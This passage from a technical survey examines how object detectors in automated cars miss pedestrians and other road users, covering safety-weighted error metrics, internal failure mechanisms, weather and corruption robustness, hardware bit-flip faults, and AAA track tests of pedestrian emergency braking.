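where *R* is the distance to the object and Δ*v* the speed at which the car is approaching it. For a person standing in the lane 40 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the TTC is 2.9 seconds. An evaluator can then give more weight to misses with a short TTC. The formula assumes that both parties keep their present speed and direction, and so it finds no danger in someone waiting at the kerb until she has already stepped off it.

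Reachability analysis replaces the single predicted path with the set of all positions that a person or vehicle could reach within assumed limits on acceleration. The time to collision (TTC) is the first moment at which the two sets overlap. Lyssenko and colleagues used this TTC to evaluate pedestrian detectors and later built safety into the training, as Kaul and colleagues report. The method's weakness is that its results depend on the chosen limits. Someone standing 4 metres to the side of the car's path can reach it in 2.0 seconds with an acceleration of 2 m/s², and in 2.8 seconds with 1 m/s². If the car arrives after 2.5 seconds, failing to detect that person counts as dangerous only under the higher limit.

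Philion and colleagues instead measured how far a detection error changes the car's planned path. Detector B's misses would change the plan, while detector A's, on the far pavement, would hardly affect it. This measure comes closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but the score depends on the particular planner as well as the detector. A planner that reacts late to pedestrians may produce much the same path with or without the woman at dusk in its input, so missing her would barely affect the detector's score. Updating the planner can also change the score of an unchanged detector.

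Kaul and colleagues avoid the planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. If the missed object keeps a constant speed, their equations reduce to

*a* = Δ*v*² / [2(*R* − Δ*v t*)]

where *t* is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For the person 40 metres ahead, the car would need 2.7 m/s², an ordinary firm stop. If the detector continues to miss her for another second, the requirement rises to 4.4 m/s². After two seconds it is 12 m/s², more than tyres can deliver on most roads. The metric records the highest value during the miss, up to a cap of 10 m/s², and calls it the Maximum Deceleration Rate. Values from 4 m/s² upwards count as critical.

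A separate metric for false positives, False Speed Reduction, multiplies the average braking demand by how long the phantom object lasts. One phantom in nuScenes lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total, although it never required hard braking. By this measure, a system with fewer phantoms can score worse. AB3DMOT produced 36,239 false car tracks on nuScenes and CenterPoint 40,172, but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and added up to one and a half times as much unnecessary braking. A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. For one vehicle that BEVFusion missed in the car's own lane, braking demand reached the cap, but a gentle lane change of about 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the collision.

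Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for critical cases. This supports the suspicion that most errors in a plain count are harmless. The metrics also flagged cases that time to collision (TTC) would not have flagged. Of 3,237 missed objects that required braking of more than 3 m/s², 32% had a TTC of over four seconds.

The braking formula leaves out sideways position, so it gives a person on the pavement the same value as a person in the lane at the same distance ahead. Kaul and colleagues therefore score an object only if a separate check finds that a collision is possible. Their main check uses reachable sets that take no account of lanes or kerbs, and it kept 98% of the missed objects. A stricter check, which predicts one path for each vehicle and tests whether the outlines overlap, kept 2%. With the looser check, about 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes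 that counted as critical were off the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. The stricter check would discard most of these, along with any car that was about to turn into the path. Kaul and colleagues evaluated only cars and trucks, which change direction less abruptly than pedestrians, and they recommend the metrics for finding errors worth inspecting, not for certifying that a system is safe.

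## Studies of where inside the detector a miss arises

When a test turns up a dangerous miss, the developer has to decide what to change. To look for the cause, the developer can compare the detector's final list with the labels and sort the errors by their appearance, or follow the missed object through the detector to find the step where it is lost. The two methods often lead to different explanations of the same miss.

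### Error types in the output

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, introduced a toolbox that needs only the detections and the labels, so it works with any detector. It sorts errors into six types:

| Type | What the output contains |
|---|---|
| Classification | A well-placed box (IoU of at least 0.5) with the wrong class |
| Localisation | A box of the right class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
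| Both | A box of the wrong class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Duplicate | A second good box on an object that already has one |
| Background | A box that overlaps no object by more than 0.1 |
| Missed | No box that would explain the miss as a classification or localisation error |

To measure how much each type of error lowers the average precision, Bolya and colleagues correct one type at a time and recalculate the score. They start from the original output each time, because a correction seems to add more when it follows others. Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, scored 61.7 on COCO. Moving its badly placed boxes onto their objects would add 6.2 points, and taking the missed objects out of the count would add 7.0. Missed objects also accounted for much of the error on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects.

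### Five mechanisms inside the detector

An object of the "missed" type may never have been a candidate, or it may have been a well-placed candidate with a score of 0.28. The output is the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues therefore used the intermediate results of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find the step that failed. They distinguish five mechanisms, in the order in which an object meets them:

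1. No candidate region. None of the proposed regions overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. In Faster R-CNN, either no anchor fits, or the anchors that fit have objectness scores too low to be among the best 1,000.
2. A box moved off the object. A candidate region did fit, but the refinement step shifted it until the IoU fell below 0.5.
3. Confusion with another class. A well-placed box exists, but only wrong classes score 0.3 or more.
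4. Confusion with background. A well-placed box exists, but no object class reaches 0.3.
5. A good box suppressed by a worse one. A well-placed box of the right class passes the threshold, and non-maximum suppression then deletes it in favour of a box with a higher score.

The woman at dusk, who had a well-placed candidate with a score of 0.28, counts as confused with background. A pedestrian whose best score is 0.01 gets the same label, although a slightly lower threshold would recover only the woman. Miller and colleagues did not count feature extraction as a possible point of failure, because the backbone neither locates nor classifies objects. If the backbone's features no longer separate a dark coat from a dark street, their test counts the miss as a classifier failure.

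### Two pedestrians and three boxes

An invented example shows how suppression can lose a person. Two pedestrians, each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, partly overlap in the image. The left edge of one is at pixel 0 and that of the other at pixel 28, so their true boxes have an IoU of only 0.18. The detector produces three boxes of the right size and height:

| Box | Left edge | Score | IoU with left person | IoU with right person | Result of suppression |
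|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.18 | Stays |
| Middle | 14 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Stays (IoU with left box 0.48) |
| Right | 24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.82 | Deleted (IoU with middle box 0.60) |

The evaluator matches the left box to the left person. The middle box overlaps the right person by only 0.48, so that box counts as a false positive and the right person as a miss, although the detector had a good box for that person. If the middle and right boxes had swapped scores, the right box would have survived and the detector would have found both people. Miller and colleagues call this mechanism "classifier calibration", since better-placed boxes should have higher scores.

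Better scores do not help if the two people's true boxes overlap too much for both to survive suppression. The suppression rule's overlap limit of 0.5 then causes the miss, but the test of Miller and colleagues gives the same label, because it checks only whether a good box with a sufficient score failed to reach the output. Raising the limit can let more duplicate boxes through. FCOS, which used 0.6, had the highest duplicate error of the detectors that Bolya and colleagues compared.

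### Results on four datasets

Miller and colleagues ran both detectors on four collections of images, none of them from driving:

| Images | Labelled objects | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: internet photographs | 36,335 | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| ExDark: internet photographs in poor light | 23,710 | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| iCubWorld: objects turned in front of a humanoid robot | 2,400 | 37.5% | 48.5% |
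| CSIRO SubT: robots exploring underground | 5,428 | 17.2% | 16.5% |

On COCO, the misses divide as follows:

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate region | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Box moved off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Confusion with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Confusion with background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Good box suppressed | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Miller and colleagues attribute the misses in the last three rows to the classifier. By their count, it causes 77.5% of all misses in Faster R-CNN and 94% in RetinaNet. Attributing the last row to the suppression rule instead lowers these shares to 70.4% and 87.4%. The classifier's share is higher in RetinaNet partly because an object that Faster R-CNN filters out in its first stage counts as having no candidate region, while the same failure in RetinaNet counts as a classifier error. Replacing the backbone with either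 of two larger ones changed none of the shares by more than two percentage points.

Miller and colleagues also sorted the same COCO misses by TIDE type. Localisation errors, with or without a wrong class, made up 41.6% of the misses for Faster R-CNN and 39.5% for RetinaNet. But the component that places the boxes failed in only 2.5% and 0.1% of cases, because these detectors produce many boxes around each object and usually at least one fits. If that box scores 0.25 and a worse one beside it scores 0.35, only the worse one reaches the output, and the error looks like bad localisation. The right-hand pedestrian in the example is also a localisation error by TIDE's rules. Improving box placement would fix very few of these errors.

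The output types remain useful for judging how dangerous a miss is. After a localisation error, the badly placed box may still make the car brake, but after a confusion with background, there may be no box near the person.

### Why the mix differed on robot images

On iCubWorld, confusion with another class became the main mechanism behind misses. Its share of misses was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 55 points higher for RetinaNet. The iCubWorld images show books, bottles and cups that a person turned at random in front of a robot, and Miller and colleagues infer that the training images showed few objects from such angles.

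Underground, confusion with background accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's, but both detectors missed fewer objects there than on COCO. Faster R-CNN's confusions with background fell from 16.8% of all objects on COCO to 14.2%, while its other misses fell from 12.0% to 3.0%. A safety engineer who reads only the shares could wrongly conclude that confusion with background had become more common. The detectors were trained for this dataset on about 28,000 of its own images and had only nine kinds of object to find, which probably left less room for mixing up classes.

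Poor light alone had little effect on where in the detector misses arose, as the distribution on ExDark, a dataset of low-light images, was much the same as on COCO. Miller and colleagues attribute this to both datasets consisting of internet photographs with similar structure and content. A car's camera is more like a robot's than a photographer's, because nobody chooses what is in the frame. The shares measured on COCO are therefore a weak basis for estimating how a detector fails in traffic.

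### Detectors without anchors or suppression

Miller and colleagues left designs newer than Faster R-CNN (2015) and RetinaNet (2017) to later work. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) reports a similar breakdown for a detector that has no anchors but still uses suppression. The detector finds small drones in data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. Of its 15,215 misses, 67.6% were objects it had detected but scored below the threshold, 21.7% had a badly placed box, and suppression had removed 8.7%. The other 2.0% had no overlapping box at any recorded score. Low scores were the main cause here too, although boxes were also hard to place on drones only a few pixels across.

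YOLO26 has a default output that works without suppression and a second output that uses suppression and is usually slightly more accurate, according to Jocher and colleagues. Some software for running the network on a particular chip lacks an operation that the default output needs, so the export automatically uses the second output instead. Two cars with the same trained model could therefore have different failure mechanisms.

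In transformer detectors such as DETR, several slots often place accurate boxes on the same object, as Park, Sobolewski and Azizan show in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024). Training teaches one of them to give a meaningful score and pushes the others towards "no object". For a single object of unmistakable class, they derive the score that minimises a slot's expected training error:

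score = *P* / [*P* + *w*(1 − *P*)]

where *P* is the probability that training would match this slot to the object, and *w*, typically 0.1, is the reduced weight given to errors on background. A slot that is certain to be matched should score 1. With *P* = 0.5 the best score is 0.91, and it falls below 0.3 only when *P* is under about 0.04. By this formula, two slots competing for one pedestrian would produce a duplicate, and a miss would require the match to be spread thinly over many slots. Park and colleagues expect more of this hedging when similar objects overlap, but support that with example images only.

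Their finding also limits what the 2022 test could show about DETR. DETR's low-scoring slots often hold accurate boxes by design, so the test would probably label most misses as confusion with background, whatever had gone wrong earlier in the detector.

Two studies look at those earlier steps. *Enhanced Training of Query-Based Object Detection via Selective Query Recollection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined the six stages in which such detectors refine their slots. For 51.4% of the objects that Deformable DETR correctly detected, an earlier stage had produced a better-placed box with a higher score. For AdaMixer, a related detector, the figure was 28.6%. More than half of these earlier boxes were only marginally better, but the score for one traffic light fell from 0.41 to 0.21, which would turn a detection into a miss at a threshold of 0.3. The percentages cover only objects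 that the detectors found, so they do not measure how often a falling score causes a miss.

*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes networks trained to reconstruct the input image from DETR's internal data at successive stages. In 92 of 100 randomly chosen misses, the object visibly faded from one reconstruction to the next. For example, a bicycle that was clear in the photograph had disappeared by the decoder stage. The fading was judged by eye, and because the sample contained only errors, the count does not show how often detected objects also fade. Some bollards, which the detector did not recognise as objects but a car still has to avoid, disappeared in the same way.

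Comparing the designs gives this picture of the five mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Without suppression or with a transformer |
|---|---|
| No candidate region | Changes form: no slot or grid position settles on the object |
| Box moved off the object | Remains possible wherever the network refines boxes in stages |
| Confusion with another class | Remains |
| Confusion with background | Remains, as a low score or "no object" |
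| Good box suppressed by a worse one | The fixed rule goes, but the network can still favour the wrong box |

Crowds also remain difficult. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that removing suppression does not by itself resolve severe occlusion, and *CrowdQuery* (2025) describes a transformer detector that puts suppression back between its decoder stages.

### What a safety engineer can use

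An engineer can use the five mechanisms as a list of internal failure modes, for example in a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each component can fail and what follows. The mechanisms also point to different remedies. Confusion with another class may call for training images from unusual angles, while losing objects in a crowd to suppression calls for a different suppression rule. The gain from a remedy is uncertain, however, because the test assigns each miss to only one mechanism, and another may still cause the miss once the first is fixed. For example, a box whose score rises from 0.28 to 0.35 can still be suppressed by a worse box that scores 0.40.

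The study does not predict whether any mechanism will occur in a given street scene, or which one. It identifies the step that failed but not the feature of the scene that made it fail. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) looks for such features by marking the parts of an image that contributed to a miss, such as a similar object nearby or a distracting background. These maps could help engineers look for triggering conditions, though they too explain only misses that have already happened.

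The test by Miller and colleagues also requires the true box around the missed object, which is unavailable while the car is driving. They suggest a warning when Faster R-CNN's first stage gives a region a high objectness score but no detection follows. Every object the detector confused with background had a region among the 1,000 candidates, but so did a great many harmless patches of the image. Newer monitors, such as the one in *LFA* (2026), learn from the detector's internal features to flag images in which the detector has probably missed something.

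## Experiments that alter the scene, the image or the hardware

Unlike tracing an object through the network, a controlled experiment can identify which feature of a scene makes a detector miss the object. The experimenter runs the detector on a set of images, changes one factor and runs it again with the same weights, threshold and labels. Because the detector always returns the same output for the same image, any difference must come from the change. For the woman at dusk, an experimenter could brighten only the street and then only her coat. If the brighter street left her score at 0.28 and the brighter coat raised it to 0.45, the dark coat would be the triggering condition.

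If detection worsens gradually as a disturbance grows, engineers can test a few strengths and estimate roughly what happens in between, but they can miss a sudden drop between two tested strengths. If the detector's confidence scores fall along with its accuracy, the car could respond by slowing down.

### Weather, darkness, blur and noise

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, turned this design into a standard test. They took three public image collections and applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. The corruptions fall into noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. The average precision *P* for each corruption *c* and severity *s* goes into one overall average:

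mean performance under corruption = (1/75) Σ *P*(*c*, *s*)

On clean street scenes from Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 on the strict COCO scale. On the corrupted versions it averaged 12.2, about a third of its clean score. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler photographs with a more lenient scoring rule, it kept 60% of its clean score.

The loss of accuracy had little to do with how much the pixels changed. Fog alters almost every pixel but leaves local structure such as edges in place, while impulse noise alters only scattered pixels but reduces accuracy drastically. Even a measure of image quality designed to match human judgement correlated only weakly with the loss, so engineers cannot tell by looking at an image how badly a detector will do on it. Detectors with larger backbones kept more of their accuracy, up to 57% on COCO, while those with more elaborate box and classifier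 stages on the same backbone kept only about 50%. This suggests that much of the loss occurs in feature extraction. The dissection by Miller and colleagues could not separate failures in that step from classifier failures.

More recent work uses photographs of real bad weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested them, without further training, on ACDC, a collection of driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how much average precision four of the detectors lost, relative to their scores on clear BDD100K images:

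| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLO11m | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

The night column overstates the loss for people and cars, the most common road users, because it gives four classes equal weight. Scores for buses and trucks fell by 73% to 91%, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Scores fell by 35% to 49% for people and by 22% to 34% for cars.

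The fog column has a different problem. Its clear and foggy images come from different datasets, so more than the weather changes between them. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), and Mahin and colleagues record any such improvement as a loss of zero. Fog does not make cars easier to see, so other differences between the datasets probably offset the harm it did.

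In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran several recent detectors on corrupted COCO images and found that average precision fell steadily as the corruption became more severe. The decline is smooth because it is averaged over thousands of objects, but for a single pedestrian the change is abrupt. If the detection threshold is 0.30 and thickening fog lowers her confidence score from 0.31 to 0.29, the detector misses her.

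A detector's confidence is only a weak indicator that an image is corrupted. Becker and colleagues tested how well confidence distinguished corrupted images from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best confidence signal scored 53 at the lowest severity of corruption and 78 at the highest. They point out that a badly degraded image may produce few or no detections, which leaves little data for a monitor that relies on them.

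Mahin and colleagues measured calibration, the average gap between a detector's scores and the share of its detections that are correct. For DETR the gap was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night, so its scores were unreliable even by day. For the three YOLO models it stayed below 0.03 in all conditions and was slightly smaller at night than by day. However, the calculation covers only the detections a model makes, so it leaves out any pedestrians the model misses. At night, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% to 36%, while its precision for people stayed near 0.75. The model therefore found a third fewer of the people present, and the car could not have inferred this from the detections it did make.

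Lidar adds a second source of information, and Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, measured how much it helps when one sensor degrades. They blurred patches of the nuScenes camera images, using the shapes of real dirt on lenses, and deleted lidar points at random. The network, BEVFusion, received no retraining. Its mean average precision was:

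| Input | Both sensors clean | Camera degraded | Lidar degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

The fused system's score barely changed with the dirty camera but fell by about a quarter with the degraded lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports that corrupting the lidar data harms the performance of fusion networks more than corrupting the images. Lidar-only detection performance dropped sharply only after a heavy loss of points, so a test with light losses could make a manufacturer overconfident.

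Kumar and colleagues degraded one sensor at a time. Real fog or snow can degrade both at once, a possible common-cause failure. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a fusion network that kept at least 99% of its score when parts of the lidar data were missing. In simulated snow, the network scored lower than an older method, which the paper explains by noting that snow degrades both sensors and so limits what fusion can gain.

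### Unfamiliar and misplaced objects

Weather changes the whole image, but a detector can also fail because of one object in a place where it never appeared in the training images. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the picture in small steps. In one series they moved an elephant around a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at another it reported a chair. The detector also stopped reporting a cup and a book that it had found in the original photograph, in some cases when the elephant was far from them.

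They repeated this with 29 images and scored each position by how well the new boxes for the original objects matched the old ones. With a loose matching criterion of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6% of positions. Much of this was ordinary occlusion, and the share was 4.5% when counting only positions where the pasted object covered none of the originally detected objects. With the same restriction and a near-exact criterion of 0.99, the share was 22.4%, which includes many small box shifts that would not matter for driving.

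Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes for these effects at a distance. One is a chain reaction in non-maximum suppression. If the pasted object hides object A, the detector no longer has a box for A, so a box for B that A's box used to suppress can now survive. Another is that each cell of a feature map draws on a region of the image much larger than the object. They illustrated this with a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 had classified as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the classification. Also blanking the background inside the box changed it to "cat", and then adding random noise outside the box changed it to "dog".

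Moving the elephant a few pixels can abruptly remove a detection or change its class. Confidence is not a reliable guide here either. In another picture, the detector recognised a pasted keyboard with high confidence but labelled a hot dog, partly covered by the keyboard, as a sandwich and a doughnut.

The experiment is weak evidence about road safety because pasting leaves sharp artificial edges around the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that these edges alone may confuse a detector. To test whether strange combinations, such as an elephant in a living room, were to blame, they also copied objects to new places within the same photograph. Similar errors occurred, but the copied objects still had artificial edges. The experiment also does not estimate how often a mattress on a motorway or a horse-drawn cart would disturb a detector.

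A newer test changes what a familiar object looks like. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran YOLOv8 on images of people from six unfamiliar domains and added a monitor that rejected images in which it predicted a miss. Among the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people in ordinary COCO photographs and 71.4% of those in bad weather. It found 37.0% of handmade figures, 19.3% of people in cartoons and 11.9% of those in tattoos. Most of these misses would be harmless on a road, since a car should ignore a tattoo or a cartoon on a billboard. But they show that what the network has learned about people depends heavily on how people look in photographs, so it could miss someone in a carnival costume or carrying a large mirror. Zimmermann and colleagues call such misses silent failures, because the detector returns an empty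 list without warning.

### Patterns designed to hide an object

An attacker can search for an alteration that makes a detector miss an object. Michaelis and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a change too small for a person to notice causes a network to make a mistake. Other alterations are visible, such as a pattern printed on an object to keep it from being detected. An alteration that works on a research model may not work on a commercial car, which combines many images and often several sensors, and whose network outsiders usually cannot inspect. A pattern that works may also fail from another angle or distance. When it succeeds, it pushes the object's score below the threshold, so the detector's output contains no low-confidence detection that could alert the rest of the car.

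In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared random and deliberate faults in the same system, altering the network's memory instead of the scene. They ran openpilot, driver-assistance software for production cars, in a driving simulator and flipped two bits in the network's weights, changing each from 0 to 1 or the reverse. When they chose the bits at random, the car came dangerously close to the one in front in 0.5% of runs. It left its lane in 1% of runs, the same rate as without any flips, and never crashed. When they deliberately chose which bits to flip and when, the car came dangerously close to the one in front in 42% of runs, left its lane in 76% and crashed in more than 85%.

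Pure detectors show the same contrast between deliberately chosen and random bit flips. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), one or two chosen flips removed over 77% of a YOLOv8 model's detection performance. Most random flips have no effect, as the next part of this section shows.

A safety argument for chance events multiplies how often an event happens by how likely it is to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible two-bit flips in a production system at over 53 billion, and if only a few of them are dangerous, a random fault will rarely cause one. An attacker can choose which bits to flip, so the rarity of dangerous flips offers no protection. The frequency of attacks depends on motive and opportunity and cannot be predicted from past failures. A successful attack may also work on every car with the same weights. The car industry therefore deals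 with deliberate manipulation under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, where the argument concerns who could gain access and what would stop them. Access is hard to restrict, however, when the attack is a printed pattern in a public street.

### Flipped bits in the chip

Bits can also flip without an attacker, for example when a neutron from cosmic radiation briefly disturbs a memory cell. A worn circuit can hold a bit permanently at 0 or 1. Engineers use fault injection to find out how such faults affect a detector. They run the network on an image, change one stored bit, run it again on the same image and compare the outputs. A network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each has 800 million bits to test, so they usually test a random sample. *TreeFI* (2026) proposes to make the sampling more efficient by first grouping values that respond similarly to flips.

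The effect depends mostly on which bit flips. The common 32-bit format stores a number as a sign, an exponent of 8 bits, which sets its order of magnitude, and a fraction of 23 bits. For a weight of 0.05, single flips give these results:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.05, changed by less than a millionth of its value |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.034 |
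| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.10 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into three detectors, some into the weights and some into the intermediate values computed for each image. They counted a flip as harmful if it changed the number of misses or false positives in the image without producing an invalid number that software could catch. Between 0.4% and 1.8% of the flips in intermediate values were harmful, compared with 1.5% to 4.2% of those in weights. Almost all the severe damage from flips in weights came from the highest exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, or 3.1%, which is consistent with the measured range.

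Most flips thus change nothing, but a few severely degrade the output. When a flip in an intermediate value did harm YOLOv3, it added an average of 36 to 333 false positives per image, depending on the dataset, and removed over 40% of the correct detections. Average confidence rose to 0.99, from between 0.51 and 0.65. Faster R-CNN produced no additional false positives but lost between a tenth and a third of its correct detections, and its confidence barely changed. A check for low scores would not have caught the fault in either detector.

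Average precision is a poor measure of the effect of these faults. Weight faults lowered it from 89.4 to 34.4 for YOLOv3 on KITTI, although they affected only about 3% of the images. The drop was this large because false positives with a confidence near 1 go to the top of the ranking. For Faster R-CNN, average precision changed by less than one point, although the faults made the detector miss many objects in the affected images. Qutub and colleagues therefore count affected images instead of objects.

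How long a fault lasts also matters. A bit flip in an intermediate value is gone by the next image, perhaps a tenth of a second later, while a corrupted weight stays until the software reloads it. When Qutub and colleagues injected permanent faults into YOLOv3's weights and tested it on a video of 126 frames, 3% of the faults created phantom objects that lasted long enough for a simple tracking program to accept them. Persistent misses of real objects were much rarer.

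Of the four kinds of disturbance, hardware faults are the kind ISO 26262 was designed for. Testing their effects requires no definition of a pedestrian, because the network's output can be compared with that of the same network on a fault-free chip. The fault also has a location and a measurable rate per hour. In an invented example, the memory holding a detector's weights suffers 10⁻⁶ bit flips per hour, and 3% of them change a detection. If every such change counts as dangerous, the rate of dangerous faults is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, three times the ASIL D target. Memory that corrects nine flips out of ten would lower the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target.

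The share of harmful flips in this calculation depends on how realistic the injected faults are. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that exposed graphics processors to neutron beams, equivalent to more than 380,000 years of natural radiation, while the chips ran detectors and other networks. YOLOv3 produced wrong detections at 8.66 times the rate predicted by injecting single flips, partly because a particle that hits the chip's control logic can corrupt 32 parallel calculations at once. Error-correcting memory reduced total errors about tenfold but could not prevent critical errors in unprotected parts of the chip. If the factor of 8.66 applied to the invented example, the rate with error correction would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, again above the target.

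Permanent defects do not resemble single flips either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated such defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events, and about half of the corrupted values had become zero. The exponent bits, which caused the damage in the study by Qutub and colleagues, flipped less often than the others. The usual method can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effects of such defects, although results from a data-centre chip may not hold for the chip in a car.

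Munir (2026) also found, in the master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, that the damage from a fault depends on its pattern. Munir added random noise to the weights of YOLOP, a network that detects vehicles and marks lanes and drivable road. In a city scene, none of 385 single-point faults pushed the object detections beyond Munir's limits, but 12 pushed the lane lines beyond them. Faults that spread along a row of weights or in a shattered-glass pattern did considerably more damage. Munir reports a detection failure rate of zero with no margin of error, but zero failures in 385 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8% (at 95% confidence). Such a loose bound can still be useful for hardware, where engineers multiply it by a very small fault rate.

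### Synthetic fog and untested factors

A computer can add fog to an image in a physically plausible way. The share of an object's contrast that survives over a distance *d* is

*e*^(−*βd*)

where *β* describes the density of the fog. At *β* = 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of her contrast. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on a version of Cityscapes with carefully simulated fog of this kind. The score fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as *β* rose from 0.005 to 0.01 and 0.02. The real fog in the study by Mahin and colleagues caused almost no loss. The two results do not contradict each other, because the fog densities, detectors and scoring rules differ, but a developer who had only one of them would reach a very different conclusion about fog. Simulated fog of uniform density also leaves out drifting banks, the glow of headlights and water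 on the lens. Deleting lidar points at random is a similar simplification, because real fog also adds false echoes.

Michaelis and colleagues argue that a detector's performance on artificially corrupted images predicts how it copes with real conditions. To test this, they added copies of the training images with the textures of paintings. This raised the score on corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2, a gain of 41%. On real images from BDD100K, it raised the score from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night, gains of 1% to 5%. The score rose in every case, which supports using artificial corruptions to compare training methods. But the gains were much smaller on real images, so a safety case cannot take its miss rate in real snow from a test with simulated snow. Part of the gap arises because the real conditions were mild. Many images labelled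 "rainy" show only wet roads, and the detector had lost almost nothing on them before the change in training.

Labels such as "fog" or "night" also cover only what the experimenters chose to vary. The 15 corruptions include snow, frost and fog, but not rain or glare from a low sun, a condition in which cars with driver assistance have crashed. Testing every pair of the 15 corruptions at every combination of their five severities takes 2,625 runs over the whole image set, and testing every set of three takes 56,875. None of these combinations would include a dark coat against a dark street, because clothing is not one of the corruptions.

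## Track tests of production cars with pedestrian dummies

In a track test, a complete production car approaches a pedestrian dummy that crosses or stands in its path. Testers can dress the dummy in a dark coat. They record whether the car brakes and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy. The test evaluates automatic emergency braking, which steps in when the driver has not reacted to a person ahead. The outcome depends on the sensors, the detector, the tracking software, the rule for when to brake, and the brakes. A track test therefore measures whether the car stops, which is what a safety goal is about, but it does not identify the component that failed.

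### A single test run

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, describes a typical procedure in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). A test driver holds the car at 40 km/h on dry, flat asphalt while a robotic platform carries an adult dummy with moving limbs across the road at 5 km/h. If the car did not brake, the middle of its bumper would hit the dummy. The dummy starts four metres to the side and needs about 3.6 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path, so the car is about 40 metres away when the dummy sets off. If the car sounds a collision warning, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second but does not brake or steer. The testers repeat any run in which the car strays more than 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane or 1.6 km/h from the set speed.

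A car braking fully, at about 1 g, stops from 40 km/h in a little over six metres. It can therefore pass the test by starting to brake about 0.6 seconds before it would hit the dummy, so a pass does not show that the car would have detected the dummy much earlier.

### AAA's tests in 2019 and 2025

AAA first tested four 2019 saloon cars, a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) gives these results for daytime:

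| Scenario | At 32 km/h | At 48 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing | Collision in 60% of runs | One car avoided the dummy in 2 of 5 runs, the others never |
| Child running out between parked cars | Collision in 89% of runs | Collision in every run |
| Two adults at the roadside | Collision in 80% of runs | One car avoided the dummies in 1 of 5 runs, the others never |

When the cars turned right into a side road that an adult dummy was crossing, none of them slowed down. At night, the four cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs, without a warning and at full speed.

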